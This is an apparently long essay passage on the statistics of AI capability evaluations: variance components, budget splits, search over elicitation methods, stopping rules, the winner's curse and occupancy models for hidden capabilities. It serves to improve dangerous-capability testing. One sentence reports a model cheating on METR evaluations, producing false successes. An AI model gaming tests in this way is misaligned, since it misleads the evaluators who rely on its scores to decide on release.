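Real evaluations have more than two sources of noise. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, divides the variance of a score among all of them. A student's essay mark, for example, depends on the question, the examiner and the day. Researchers estimate how much each source contributes, then use those estimates to predict the precision of other designs, such as one with fewer questions and more examiners.

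Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts this theory to language models under the name total evaluation error. With T tasks, P prompt variants, J judge models and R repeats of each combination, and leaving out the terms for temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), the variance of the average score is

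σ²(task)/T + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(judge)/J
+ σ²(task × prompt)/(T·P) + σ²(task × judge)/(T·J) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(P·J)
+ σ²(other)/(T·P·J) + σ²(repeat)/(T·P·J·R)

Each σ² is a variance component, the part of the variance that comes from one source. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, as when one judge is unusually strict on one kind of task. Testing more tasks shrinks only the terms with T in the denominator. If an evaluator uses a single prompt and a single judge, the noise from those choices remains however many tasks are tested, and an interval that ignores it narrows around the wrong value. On matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, Messing's simulated 95% intervals from one prompt and one judge had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000.

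The variance components differ greatly between benchmarks, so the best way to split a budget does too. Messing analysed 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which models judge whether a response is harmful. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each was predicted to cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five prompts and eight repeats was predicted to cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

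MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is scored with an answer key rather than a judge. Differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance, and everything connected with prompts made up 2.7%. Messing compared three ways to use the same number of model calls: asking each question three times, asking as many different questions as possible, and using the variance components to choose what to add next. The third approach also began by adding questions, and moved on to other prompts only after using all 200. At larger budgets, its error fell to about half that of the second approach. Most of this advantage therefore comes from being able to add prompts after the questions run out. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the third approach at every budget.

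The low figure for prompts on MMLU excludes a fifth prompt that Messing tried. That prompt didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance from prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone who already knows which prompts work. But testers commonly miss a capability because a prompt is badly designed, and on an unfamiliar task they may not recognise the problem. A small variance component for prompts shows only that the prompts in the study gave similar results, and those prompts may all share the same fault.

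For AI agents, Messing counts each scaffold as a prompt variant. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks by 17 models in six scaffolds, and found that the effect of a scaffold on a particular model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If a model is tested in only one scaffold, this variation alone gives its score a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, however many tasks it attempts. Averaging over four scaffolds would halve that margin. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation from tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

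Treating scaffolds this way assumes that they are interchangeable samples from a larger collection. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the task, answer format and amount of reasoning the same, and treats the choice of model as a fixed decision because evaluators choose models on purpose. By that standard, a default scaffold and a full-effort one are not interchangeable, because engineers build the second expecting it to be better, often with a larger token budget. The estimate should measure its advantage as a gain. Variation between several competent scaffolds of about the same cost fits Messing's statistical model much better.

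### Which tasks should the score describe?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes a related approach. According to Messing, it uses a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression suited to right-or-wrong answers, to separate variation between items from variation within them. It also distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark from its generalized accuracy. Messing's framework covers more sources of error, including judges and their interactions with prompts.

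The best way to spend a budget can depend on which kind of accuracy the evaluator wants. If an evaluator has run all 100 tasks in a benchmark and cares only about those tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and only repeated runs can make the score more precise. If the evaluator wants to know how well the model does on tasks of that type, the 100 tasks are a sample. When every task costs the same to run, the budget is then better spent on new tasks than on repeats, because new tasks reduce the noise from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, while repeats reduce only the second.

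New tasks aren't free, though. If building a task costs c_t and running it once costs c_r, the square-root rule gives the best number of runs per task:

R = √(c_t·σ²(within) / c_r·σ²(between))

Here σ²(within) is the variance between runs of the same task, and σ²(between) is the variance between tasks. If the two variances are equal, and a cyber task costs $5,000 to build and $10 to run, the evaluator should run each task about 22 times. If there is a large supply of ready-made tasks, it is best to run each one once.

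Running each task once can give an accurate score without showing that the score is accurate. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each. If all five runs of each task would give the same result, one run per task gives the exact average for all 4,400 runs. But the evaluator can't know from one run per task that the others would have agreed, so a valid confidence interval has to be wide.

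Their solution is to repeat a random sample of tasks and count how often the two results differ. With a budget of 1,100 runs, this means running all 880 tasks once and 220 of them a second time. They compared this plan with drawing 1,100 runs at random from the 4,400 recorded for each of 16 model configurations. Their plan gave narrower intervals for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%, and its median squared error was 87% lower. Much of the improvement in accuracy probably comes from covering every task, since a random draw of 1,100 runs would miss about 210 of the 880.

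The results were much worse for longer tests. The plan gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions when agents could make up to two attempts, and in only 27 of 528 when runs had up to 1,000 responses. A method developed on short coding questions may therefore not save money on long agent tasks. Cheng and colleagues also warn against treating efficiency estimates as guarantees of safety.

Their distinction between getting the score right and knowing it is right also applies to elicitation. If full effort would not raise the score, standard runs already give the right answer, but evaluators can confirm this only by running a random subset at full effort.

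### When the pilot is too small

An evaluator who has to run every task several times can also give some tasks more runs than others. A task that the model solves half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5 from run to run, and one that it solves 1% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.1. To estimate the average score precisely, the evaluator should make each task's number of runs proportional to its standard deviation (Neyman allocation), so the first task would get five times as many runs as the second.

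The evaluator doesn't know these standard deviations in advance and must spend part of the budget estimating them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, measured how much of the benefit remains when the standard deviations have to be estimated. They collected 1,024 answers from each of six models to each of 1,418 problems, divided into 18 groups, and used the results to simulate evaluations with 8 to 64 runs per task.

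| Method | Reduction in variance compared with equal runs |
|---|---|
| True success rates known | 59% to 61% |
| Plain estimates from a pilot, tuned afterwards | 6% to 9% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 13% to 34% |

The plain method fails because a short pilot often contains only failures or only successes. The estimated variance is then zero, and the task usually gets just one more run. Shen and colleagues avoid this by combining the results of all tasks, which keeps every task's estimated variance above zero. Their gains grew with the budget, but their method did up to 2.4% worse than an equal split for one combination of model and benchmark.

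A small pilot can do more damage when the evaluator uses it to divide money between standard and full-effort runs. In the earlier example, full effort helps on 15% of tasks, so a pilot on ten tasks has a 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, chance of showing no gain. The evaluator would then estimate b as zero, buy no more full-effort runs, and report about 30% for a model that can reach 45%. Spending half the money on each kind of run would avoid this error, although it is not the best split.

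Smaller errors in the pilot increase the variance much less. If an even split of spending is best and the pilot overestimates b by a factor of four, the variance is 12.5% higher than it would be with the even split. A sensible precaution is to start from an even split, use the pilot only to adjust it, and keep a minimum share for full-effort runs regardless of the pilot's results.

Neyman allocation also has a drawback for safety tests. It gives few runs to tasks the model almost never solves, because they hardly affect the average. Pilditch's stopping rule tests these tasks for longer in case of a rare success.

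Even when safety is not involved, the best allocation can depend on which error the evaluator wants to reduce. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) aims to keep the largest error on any single answer small, rather than the error of the average. Its rule makes the number of judge queries for each answer proportional to the variance of that answer's scores, while Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation. If one answer's scores have five times the standard deviation of another's, it gets 25 times as many queries under this rule and five times as many under Neyman allocation.

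### An average over protocols or the best one

All these methods except Saha and colleagues' aim to estimate an average. People often need an average over protocols, for example to compare two models fairly or to predict results for ordinary users who won't search for the best scaffold. But a safety decision often depends on reachable capability, θ*, which is a maximum.

Suppose four of five protocols have a true success rate of 0% on a set of hacking tasks, and the fifth has a rate of 40%. With enough runs, an evaluator could measure the 8% average to within a fraction of a percentage point, but an attacker would use the protocol that works 40% of the time. Adding more poor protocols would lower the average further without making the model safer.

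The difference also matters when protocols are more alike. If the true scores of six scaffolds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the best of the six is on average 4.4 points above their mean. Messing uses the same mathematics to show how developers can exploit a leaderboard. A developer who submits 27 equally good variants to Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best would gain an expected 56 rating points if one judge and one prompt decided the scores. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce this to 32. Averaging helps there because the differences between variants are noise. But if a scaffold really does make a model better at hacking, averaging hides the result that the evaluator was looking for.

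The highest score among several protocols reflects luck as well as real differences. If ten protocols all have a true success rate of 20% and the evaluator tries each on a separate set of 100 tasks, the best will score about 26% on average. The evaluator therefore needs to keep part of the budget for running the leading protocol again on new tasks. The square-root rule can help decide how many tasks that final run should cover, but not how many protocols to try before it.

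## How should a budget be split to detect a dangerous capability?

One genuine success shows that a model has a dangerous capability, so an evaluator trying to detect it should spend the budget where a first success is most likely. The evaluator doesn't need a precise average success rate. Until a run succeeds, the evaluator has to keep choosing whether to run the same protocol again, try a different one, or stop.

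### The limit on repetition

A model that succeeds in a fraction q of runs under some protocol has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of failing n independent runs in a row. For 300 runs, this chance is 5% when q is about 1%, which gives the 95% bound mentioned earlier.

That bound doesn't help if the model has the capability but can't show it under this protocol, perhaps because the scaffold lacks a tool. Let b be the chance that the protocol is blind in this way, and p the prior probability that the model has the capability. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is capable after n failures is

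pM ÷ (1 − p + pM), where M = b + (1 − b)(1 − q)ⁿ

M is the chance that a capable model fails every run. As n grows, (1 − q)ⁿ shrinks towards zero but b stays the same, so the probability never falls below

pb ÷ (1 − p + pb)

If p and b are both 20%, this floor is 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 4.8%. The next table assumes that a capable model succeeds in 1% of runs when the protocol is not blind.

| Failed runs | Chance that the model is capable, b = 0 | Chance that the model is capable, b = 20% |
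|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 4.8% |

Before the first run, a blind protocol accounts for a fifth of the cases in which a capable model would go undetected. That share rises to half after about 138 failures and to five-sixths after 300. More runs can reduce only the cases in which the protocol isn't blind.

Whether a floor of 4.8% is low enough depends on the decision. In the earlier release example, the developer would release at any probability below 10% if the harm were 100. If the harm were 500, the limit would be 2%, and no number of runs under this protocol could bring the probability that low. The evaluator would first have to reduce b to about 8%. An evaluator who starts from the neutral assumption about detection rates would need 11 recoveries in 11 known-answer tests to do that, provided that natural failures are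 no harder to overcome than planted ones.

### More runs or more protocols

Adding a protocol can also lower the floor. Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 runs, and building each protocol after the first costs as much as 100 runs. Each protocol has a 20% chance of being blind, which includes a 5% chance that no protocol the team can build would reveal the capability. Otherwise, the protocols are blind independently of one another. The other assumptions are the same as before.

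| Protocols | Runs of each | Chance that the model is capable if every run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 450 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 266 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 175 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 120 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 83 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 37 | 3.2% |

Adding a second protocol brings most of the benefit, and three to five protocols work about equally well. With eight, the team spends so much of the budget on building protocols that it can't run any of them often enough.

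The best split depends on how often the model succeeds and how different the protocols are. If a capable model succeeds in only one run in 1,000, a single protocol leaves an 11.0% chance and two leave 11.3%, so not splitting the budget is slightly better. If 15 of the 20 percentage points of blindness are common to all the protocols, four protocols leave a 3.7% chance instead of 1.4%. Three rewordings of one prompt are likely to fail together, while a new set of tools and a round of fine-tuning are more likely to fail for different reasons.

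### Tests near the frontier and tests of severe danger

The evaluator also has to choose which tasks to build and run. Some test for capabilities just beyond those of earlier models, while others test for much more dangerous ones. Bova and colleagues model this choice by placing all dangerous capabilities on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. The current model's true level on this scale is y_t.

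The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which tests around danger level y reveal that a model can reach that level, ignoring tests at more dangerous levels. Tests above the model's true level always fail. The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test succeeds.

Over a short stretch of the scale with width Δ, the chance of detecting nothing is about 1 − r(y)Δ. Multiplying these chances for all the stretches between some level y and the model's true level gives the distribution of the estimate:

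P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−A), where A is the area under r between y and y_t

Bova and colleagues derive two measures of failure from this distribution. The first, bias, is the average difference between the estimate and the true level. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate soon falls short by about 1/k on average. The second, lag, is how far models advance past a danger threshold before a test detects the crossing.

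The first example has a threshold at level 5 and the same sensitivity along the whole scale. The published results are consistent with sensitivities of 2 for a strong test suite and 0.5 for a weak one. With these values, the estimate falls short by about 0.5 levels with the strong suite and 2 with the weak one, and the expected lags are 0.5 and 1.5 levels. When models reach level 10, there is still an 8% chance that the weak suite has missed the crossing.

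In the second example, sensitivity drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, as it might if evaluators had no money to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing is now:

- Strong suite: exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = exp(−2.4), or about 9%
- Weak suite: exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = exp(−0.9), or about 41%

The weak suite's expected lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 levels, but only because many late detections have become misses, which the lag doesn't count.

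The same arithmetic can help decide where to place new tests. Suppose the evaluator with the weak suite can add one unit of area. Adding it between levels 5 and 6 or spreading it between 6 and 10 has the same effect for a level-10 model, lowering the chance of a miss from 41% to 15%. For a level-6 model, the chance of a miss is 22% with the first option and 61% with the second. Tests just above the threshold are more useful because every model that has crossed it by a clear margin can pass them.

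Bova and colleagues nevertheless advise against concentrating on one part of the scale. Evaluators who test only near the current frontier choose their next tests using an estimate that is already too low, so the bias grows. Those who test only around a distant threshold can't see models approaching it, and may find out too late that they set it too high. If the threshold lies beyond the range that good tests cover, the chance of missing when a model crosses it is over 80%. They recommend balancing tests near the estimated frontier with tests of more severe danger in every period, but don't propose a ratio.

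Evaluators can take these figures only so literally, because the model assumes a single scale, which can't represent an AI that is dangerous at hacking but harmless in biology. An evaluator could use a separate scale for each field, but would then have to divide the budget between fields and could miss dangers that come from combining abilities. Bova and colleagues expect the greatest risks to come from agents with several dangerous capabilities at once, but leave modelling such agents to later work.

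They also assume that there are no false positives, which they say keeps the mathematics manageable. Because the estimate is a maximum, one false success at a high level overrides every other result. If a suite has 40 tests above the model's true level and each has a 1% chance of a false success, the estimate will be too high about a third of the time. METR's experience with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows that this is a practical concern. Bova and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, that people working to a deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false positive. Checking whether the model succeeds again on a fresh task helps with both problems.

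Less obviously, the model also assumes that detections at different levels are independent. If every test uses the same scaffold, and there is a 20% chance that the scaffold hides the capability in all of them, the strong suite's chance of missing the crossing rises from 9% to 27%. Adding tests at any level can't bring it below 20%. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer sensitivities from real evaluations and did not attempt a full case study, so the model is better for comparing plans than for predicting how often a suite will fail.

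### Which elicitation method to try next

Choosing between elicitation methods resembles a problem that Weitzman solved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes. Opening one costs money and reveals a reward, and the searcher keeps only the best reward found. For an evaluator, each box is an untried method, and the reward X is how much the method raises the score. The cost c has to be in the same units, so a cost of 2 means the evaluator would give up two points of improvement to save the money.

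Weitzman's solution gives each box an index z, which he calls its reservation price. Without the discounting for delay that Weitzman includes, it solves the equation that *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) uses:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

If an evaluator already had an improvement of z, trying the method would add just enough, on average, to cover its cost. The rule is to try the method with the highest index first, and to stop once the best improvement so far exceeds every remaining index. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) points out that a box's index depends only on that box's cost and rewards, so the evaluator can calculate each method's index separately.

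If a method raises the score by R points with probability p and otherwise does nothing, the equation becomes c = p(R − z), which gives z = R − c/p.

| Method | Cost | Chance of success | Improvement if it succeeds | Expected net gain | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 | 50% | 30 points | 13 | 26 |
| Long shot | 1 | 10% | 50 points | 4 | 40 |

The long shot goes first, although its expected net gain is much smaller. An evaluator who started with the reliable method would always pay for both, because the long shot's index of 40 is higher than the 30 points the reliable method can gain. An evaluator who starts with the long shot has a 10% chance of gaining 50 points and can then skip the reliable method. This saving raises the expected net result from 15.5 to 15.7.

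The advantage is small, as it is in Weitzman's example of two research projects, where the better order is worth 56.3 and the other 55.9. But the evaluator doesn't need accurate inputs to get the order right, because the long shot should go first as long as its chance of success is above about 4%. A method's index also doesn't depend on how badly the method does when it fails.

The order can reverse if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model is above a danger threshold. If the threshold is 20 points above the current score, success with either method would settle the question. The rewards are then equal, and Weitzman shows that the searcher should start with the method that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. That chance is 25% for the reliable method and 10% for the long shot. Starting with the reliable method costs 2.5 on average, compared with 2.8 for the other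 order. If the threshold is 40 points away, only the long shot can reach it, and the reliable method has no value unless the team can combine the two. Before ranking the methods, the evaluator therefore has to decide what size of improvement would matter.

Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions, and several of them fail in elicitation work. For example, the rule assumes that the searcher can open as many boxes as seem worthwhile, but an evaluator may have time for only one method before release. If the aim is a higher score, that evaluator should pick the reliable method, because its expected net gain is 13 rather than 4.

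Another assumption is that the rewards are independent. In a search for a dangerous capability they aren't, because each failure makes it less likely that the model has the capability, which lowers the chances of every remaining method. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is capable, and two methods would each reveal the capability in half of capable models, independently of each other. The first method has a 10% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the model is capable drops to 11%, and the second method has a 5.6% chance of success. If a detection is worth 12 and each method costs 1, the first method is worth trying and the second isn't. An evaluator who assumed the rewards were independent would still give the second method a 10% chance and would keep testing too long.

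After one method fails, others that tend to fail for the same reason lose even more of their value. Weitzman expects that, other things being equal, it is better to open a box whose contents give information about the other boxes, but says this is hard to turn into a simple rule. An evaluator can still apply the idea informally. For example, a quick trial of fine-tuning on a few demonstrations may show whether a longer, more expensive attempt is worthwhile.

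Weitzman's rule also assumes that the searcher keeps only one reward, but an evaluator can combine a new scaffold with a fine-tuned model. Nor does the rule cover parallel searches. A team with only a few days of access may have to try several methods at once, in which case the order hardly matters.

### When to stop running a protocol

Each protocol also needs a stopping point. Optstop, the AISI software that Pilditch describes, ends testing when the 97% credible interval for the success rate is narrower than a chosen width, five percentage points by default. A credible interval is a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. Optstop applies this rule to single tasks, which it may run several times, and to groups of tasks. As a fallback, it can end testing when the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

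When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, to avoid missing rare successes. The interval therefore has to be narrower than one percentage point.

This extra caution did not affect Pilditch's savings of 57% to 97%, because the success rate was about 5% even in the lowest-scoring setting. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with 2,000 planned runs and a success rate of 0.65%. Without the caution, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, optstop stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. This reduced the saving from 94% to about 55%, and the lower figure is probably a better guide to what evaluators can save when successes are rare.

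The default settings may be less cautious than this suggests. In the simulation, Pilditch applied the extra caution to any estimate below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. If the software compares the 2.7% estimate with the default, it would not apply the extra caution and would stop after 120 runs. Evaluators testing for rare successes should consider a higher threshold.

Stopping a whole group early can also leave some tasks untried. Suppose a model can do only one of 200 tasks, and the first 120 runs cover 120 different tasks in random order. There is a 40% chance that the model hasn't yet attempted the one it can do. Users define the groups, so an evaluator can put the most important tasks in a separate group and make sure each one runs.

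Even the cautious version leaves 1,090 of the 2,000 runs unused. At AISI's average of about $10 per cyber run, that saves nearly $11,000, which could pay for another protocol. Pilditch likewise suggests using the saved effort to study rare events and the limits of a model's abilities.

Optstop can't show that the elicitation was adequate, because its interval describes only θ(e). A broken tool may even cause testing to stop earlier, since it makes the model fail consistently.

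The extra caution doesn't change this, because it only adds runs of the same protocol. With a 20% chance of blindness, as in the first table, the chance that the model is capable falls to 5.0% after 450 failures and only to 4.8% after another 460. At that point, an evaluator would do better to try another method, even though a precision rule might require more runs. Results from the new method need a separate group, because optstop assumes that the runs within a group are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Changing the scaffold partway through a group would break that assumption.

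### The best of many protocols

Trying several protocols makes a detection more likely, but luck inflates the highest score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this bias occurs even though choosing a prompt doesn't change the model. Researchers keep some data aside when they compare prompts so that the choice doesn't bias the final score.

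Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. On tasks not used in earlier rounds, their formula for the average overstatement of the winner's score can be written as

κ × e² ÷ √(s² + e²)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true performance, and e is the standard error of each score. The factor κ grows with the number of candidates and is about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16. Only noise that differs between candidates counts towards e. Testing every candidate on the same tasks removes some of this noise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers all the scores. Luck still affects which candidate does best on those tasks.

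The next table shows the formula's results for protocols with an average success rate of about 20%. The calculation uses 3.5 points for s, which is Messing's estimate for scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, and treats the noise in each score as independent.

| Tasks | Overstatement, best of 4 (points) | Overstatement, best of 16 (points) | True advantage over the average, best of 16 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
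| 25 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

With 25 tasks and 16 protocols, the highest-scoring protocol appears to be 15.5 points better than average, but 13 of those points are luck. Using more tasks reduces this overstatement and helps the evaluator pick a protocol that really is better.

Hu and Tang found errors of this size in practice. In a pre-registered study, the final version's score on the tasks used for selection exceeded its accuracy on 600 other tasks by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. With 16 tasks, the validation scores of two established tools for improving prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2, also overstated the gain, by 26 and 7 points respectively.

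The remedy is to score the winner again on new tasks. Hu and Tang report that 64 new tasks were enough to remove the bias in the reported gain on average, although a single estimate was still off by about six points. Rescoring makes the reported gain less biased, but it doesn't necessarily help evaluators choose a better version. In Hu and Tang's experiments, requiring stronger evidence before accepting a new version did not lead to better final versions than keeping the highest scorer.

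Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate remedy, in which the evaluator finishes the search, freezes a shortlist and takes a new pool of tasks. The evaluator then repeatedly splits this pool in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. In tests with 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, the usual practice of reporting the winner's score on the tasks used to select it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points higher, on average, than the reference value.

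Part of that difference arises because the reference value is a weighted average of the whole shortlist. With the settings in the main experiments, a protocol that scores 60% gets only about 1.5 times the weight of one that scores 20%. An average like this may suit someone who wants to know how well a tuning procedure works in general. In a search for a dangerous capability, the low scores of the other protocols would pull down the result from the one that worked, so the simpler method of picking a winner and scoring it on fresh tasks fits better.

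*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies the same bias in language model leaderboards. It finds that correcting the scores reduces the inflation, but models with nearly equal scores remain hard to rank. That difficulty matters less in a safety test, because if two protocols are almost equally good at revealing a capability, evaluators can use either one.

The winner's curse inflates success rates, but a genuine success is still evidence of the capability. More attempts also create more chances for false successes. With 16 protocols, 100 tasks and a 0.1% chance of a false success in each run, the chance of at least one is 80%. Before reporting a detection, the evaluator should read the transcript and try the same protocol again on a new task.

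Holding tasks back for a final test is hard when a suite contains only a few that are dangerous enough to matter. A team can develop its protocols on easier tasks in the same field and save the dangerous ones for the final test, but it may then choose a protocol that works only on easy tasks. If the final test finds nothing, the team can try more protocols on the dangerous tasks. A verified success would count as a detection, but the team would need new tasks to estimate how often the model succeeds.

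## When can the two uncertainties not be separated?

New tasks and extra runs reduce the noise in a score, but even an unlimited number of both would leave some questions about a model unanswered. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. A model's reachable capability is often not identifiable from its test scores.

Suppose that a share ψ (the Greek letter psi) of the tasks in a suite is within the model's reach, and that a single run succeeds on each of those tasks with probability d. If the evaluator runs every task once, the expected score is

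y = ψd

A score of 10% fits a model that can do 10% of the tasks and always shows it. It also fits one that can do 20% and shows it half the time, or 40% and shows it a quarter of the time. A test suite ten times as large would measure the 10% more precisely, but it wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

### What repeat runs can separate

Ecologists face the same problem when they survey animals, because a species can live at a site without anyone seeing or hearing it. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, proposed what ecologists now call an occupancy model. Observers visit each site several times. If they detect the species only on the second and fourth of five visits, the probability of that record is

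ψ(1 − d)d(1 − d)d(1 − d)

A site with no detections has two possible explanations, so its probability is a sum:

ψ(1 − d)⁵ + (1 − ψ)

The first term is the chance that the species is present but all five visits miss it, and the second is the chance that it is absent. The ecologist multiplies the probabilities for all the sites and looks for the values of ψ and d that make the records most likely.

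With two runs of each task, the idea reduces to a short calculation. Let s be the share of tasks that the model solves both times. If d is the same for every reachable task, s equals ψd², which gives

d = s ÷ y and ψ = y² ÷ s

If a model scores 10% on each of two runs and solves 2.5% of the tasks in both, it repeats a quarter of its successes, so d is 25% and ψ is 40%. If it solves the same 10% of tasks in both runs, d is 100% and ψ is 10%. This is the capture–recapture formula again, with two runs in place of two teams.

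In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, estimates of the share of sites where a species lived had little bias with five or more visits if each visit had at least a 30% chance of detecting the species. Two visits were enough only if that chance was at least 50%. When detection was less likely, the method sometimes gave an estimate of 100%. In a field study, volunteers heard American toads at 34% of 29 wetland sites around Washington and Baltimore, and the model estimated the true share at about 49%, with a standard error of 13 points.

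McFadyen and colleagues separate two similar quantities for language models. A model's reach is the share of tasks that it solves in at least two runs, and its reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and greater reliability on five. However, this measure of reach does not correct for missed tasks. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in each run, it has only a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, so most such tasks would count as out of reach. Some of the apparent gain in reach may therefore be a gain in reliability.

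The occupancy model assumes that nothing changes at a site between visits, that detections at different sites are independent, and that observers never report a species that isn't there. In AI testing, cheating and lucky guesses break the last assumption. Royle and Link (2006) warn in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors* that even a low rate of false detections can bias the estimate severely. Suppose a model can't do any of the tasks but produces a false success in 2% of runs. Then y is 2% and s is 0.04%, so the two-run formula gives ψ = 100%, and the evaluator would conclude that the model can do every task but rarely succeeds.

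### Tasks that every run misses

The calculation also assumes that d is the same for every task the model can do. Suppose a model can do 40% of the tasks, but the scaffold lacks a tool that three-quarters of those tasks require, and the model solves the rest in every run. The average d is still 25%, but y and s are now both 10%. The formula therefore gives a ψ of 10% instead of 40%, and the perfect consistency between runs can make that estimate look reliable.

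*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) describes the equivalent case of animals that no trap can catch. Link writes that analysts generally dismiss this case by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities can't dismiss it this way, because the unobserved capabilities may be the dangerous ones.

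Link also shows that the problem remains even if every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point. He constructs two patterns of variation between animals that produce identical expected records over six trapping sessions. For every 100 animals caught, one pattern implies about 22 uncaught and the other about 15. He concluded in an earlier paper, *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003), that even very large samples can't distinguish between reasonable models of this kind.

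*Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Royle, 2006) shows the same difficulty in occupancy models. The next table gives the results for five visits per site. Each row assumes a different pattern of detection rates across the occupied sites.

| Assumed detection rates | Sites occupied | No detections | One | Two | Three | Four or five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at all sites | 51% | 63.0% | 20.5% | 12.2% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
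| Two groups of sites | 62% | 63.0% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Normal distribution of log-odds | 75% | 63.0% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Beta distribution | 91% | 63.0% | 22.3% | 9.6% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

The last three rows predict almost the same records, yet the share of occupied sites ranges from 62% to 91%. Ten or twenty visits generally made only a marginal difference. Royle found a similar spread in real data. Observers detected tree swallows at 58% of 50 roadside stops over 11 visits, and models that fitted the records about equally well gave estimates of the true share ranging from 67% to 92%.

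*Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* (Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulated landscapes. In the first, birds occupy 50% of the sites, and each visit to an occupied site detects them with probability 0.8. In the second, they occupy 80%, but most occupied sites have a detection rate near either zero or one. With two visits per site, the expected shares of sites with no, one and two detections are 52%, 16% and 32% in the first landscape and 51%, 18% and 31% in the second. A basic occupancy model estimated occupancy at 50% in the first and 52% in the second. Even with ten visits, its estimate for the second rose only to 64%.

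Statisticians disagree about how serious this is. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied to Link with a general criterion for when such models are identifiable. Link accepts that the population size is identifiable if the analyst knows which family of distributions the detection rates follow, but he objects that analysts rarely have grounds for choosing one family over another. Evaluators have the same problem, since nobody knows how the chance of success varies across tasks that a model has never been seen to solve.

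The data still provide a lower bound on ψ. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, show that one standard type of estimate of the undetected share converges to the sharpest lower bound the data can support. With two runs per task, the bound on ψ is y² ÷ s. If d varies between tasks, the average of d² is larger than the square of the average d, so the formula underestimates ψ. In the second bird landscape, the bound is 51% and the truth is 80%. Royle found that the competing estimates of ψ move closer together when detection rates are higher, so a better protocol helps even if nobody can measure how d varies.

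### Does fine-tuning teach or reveal?

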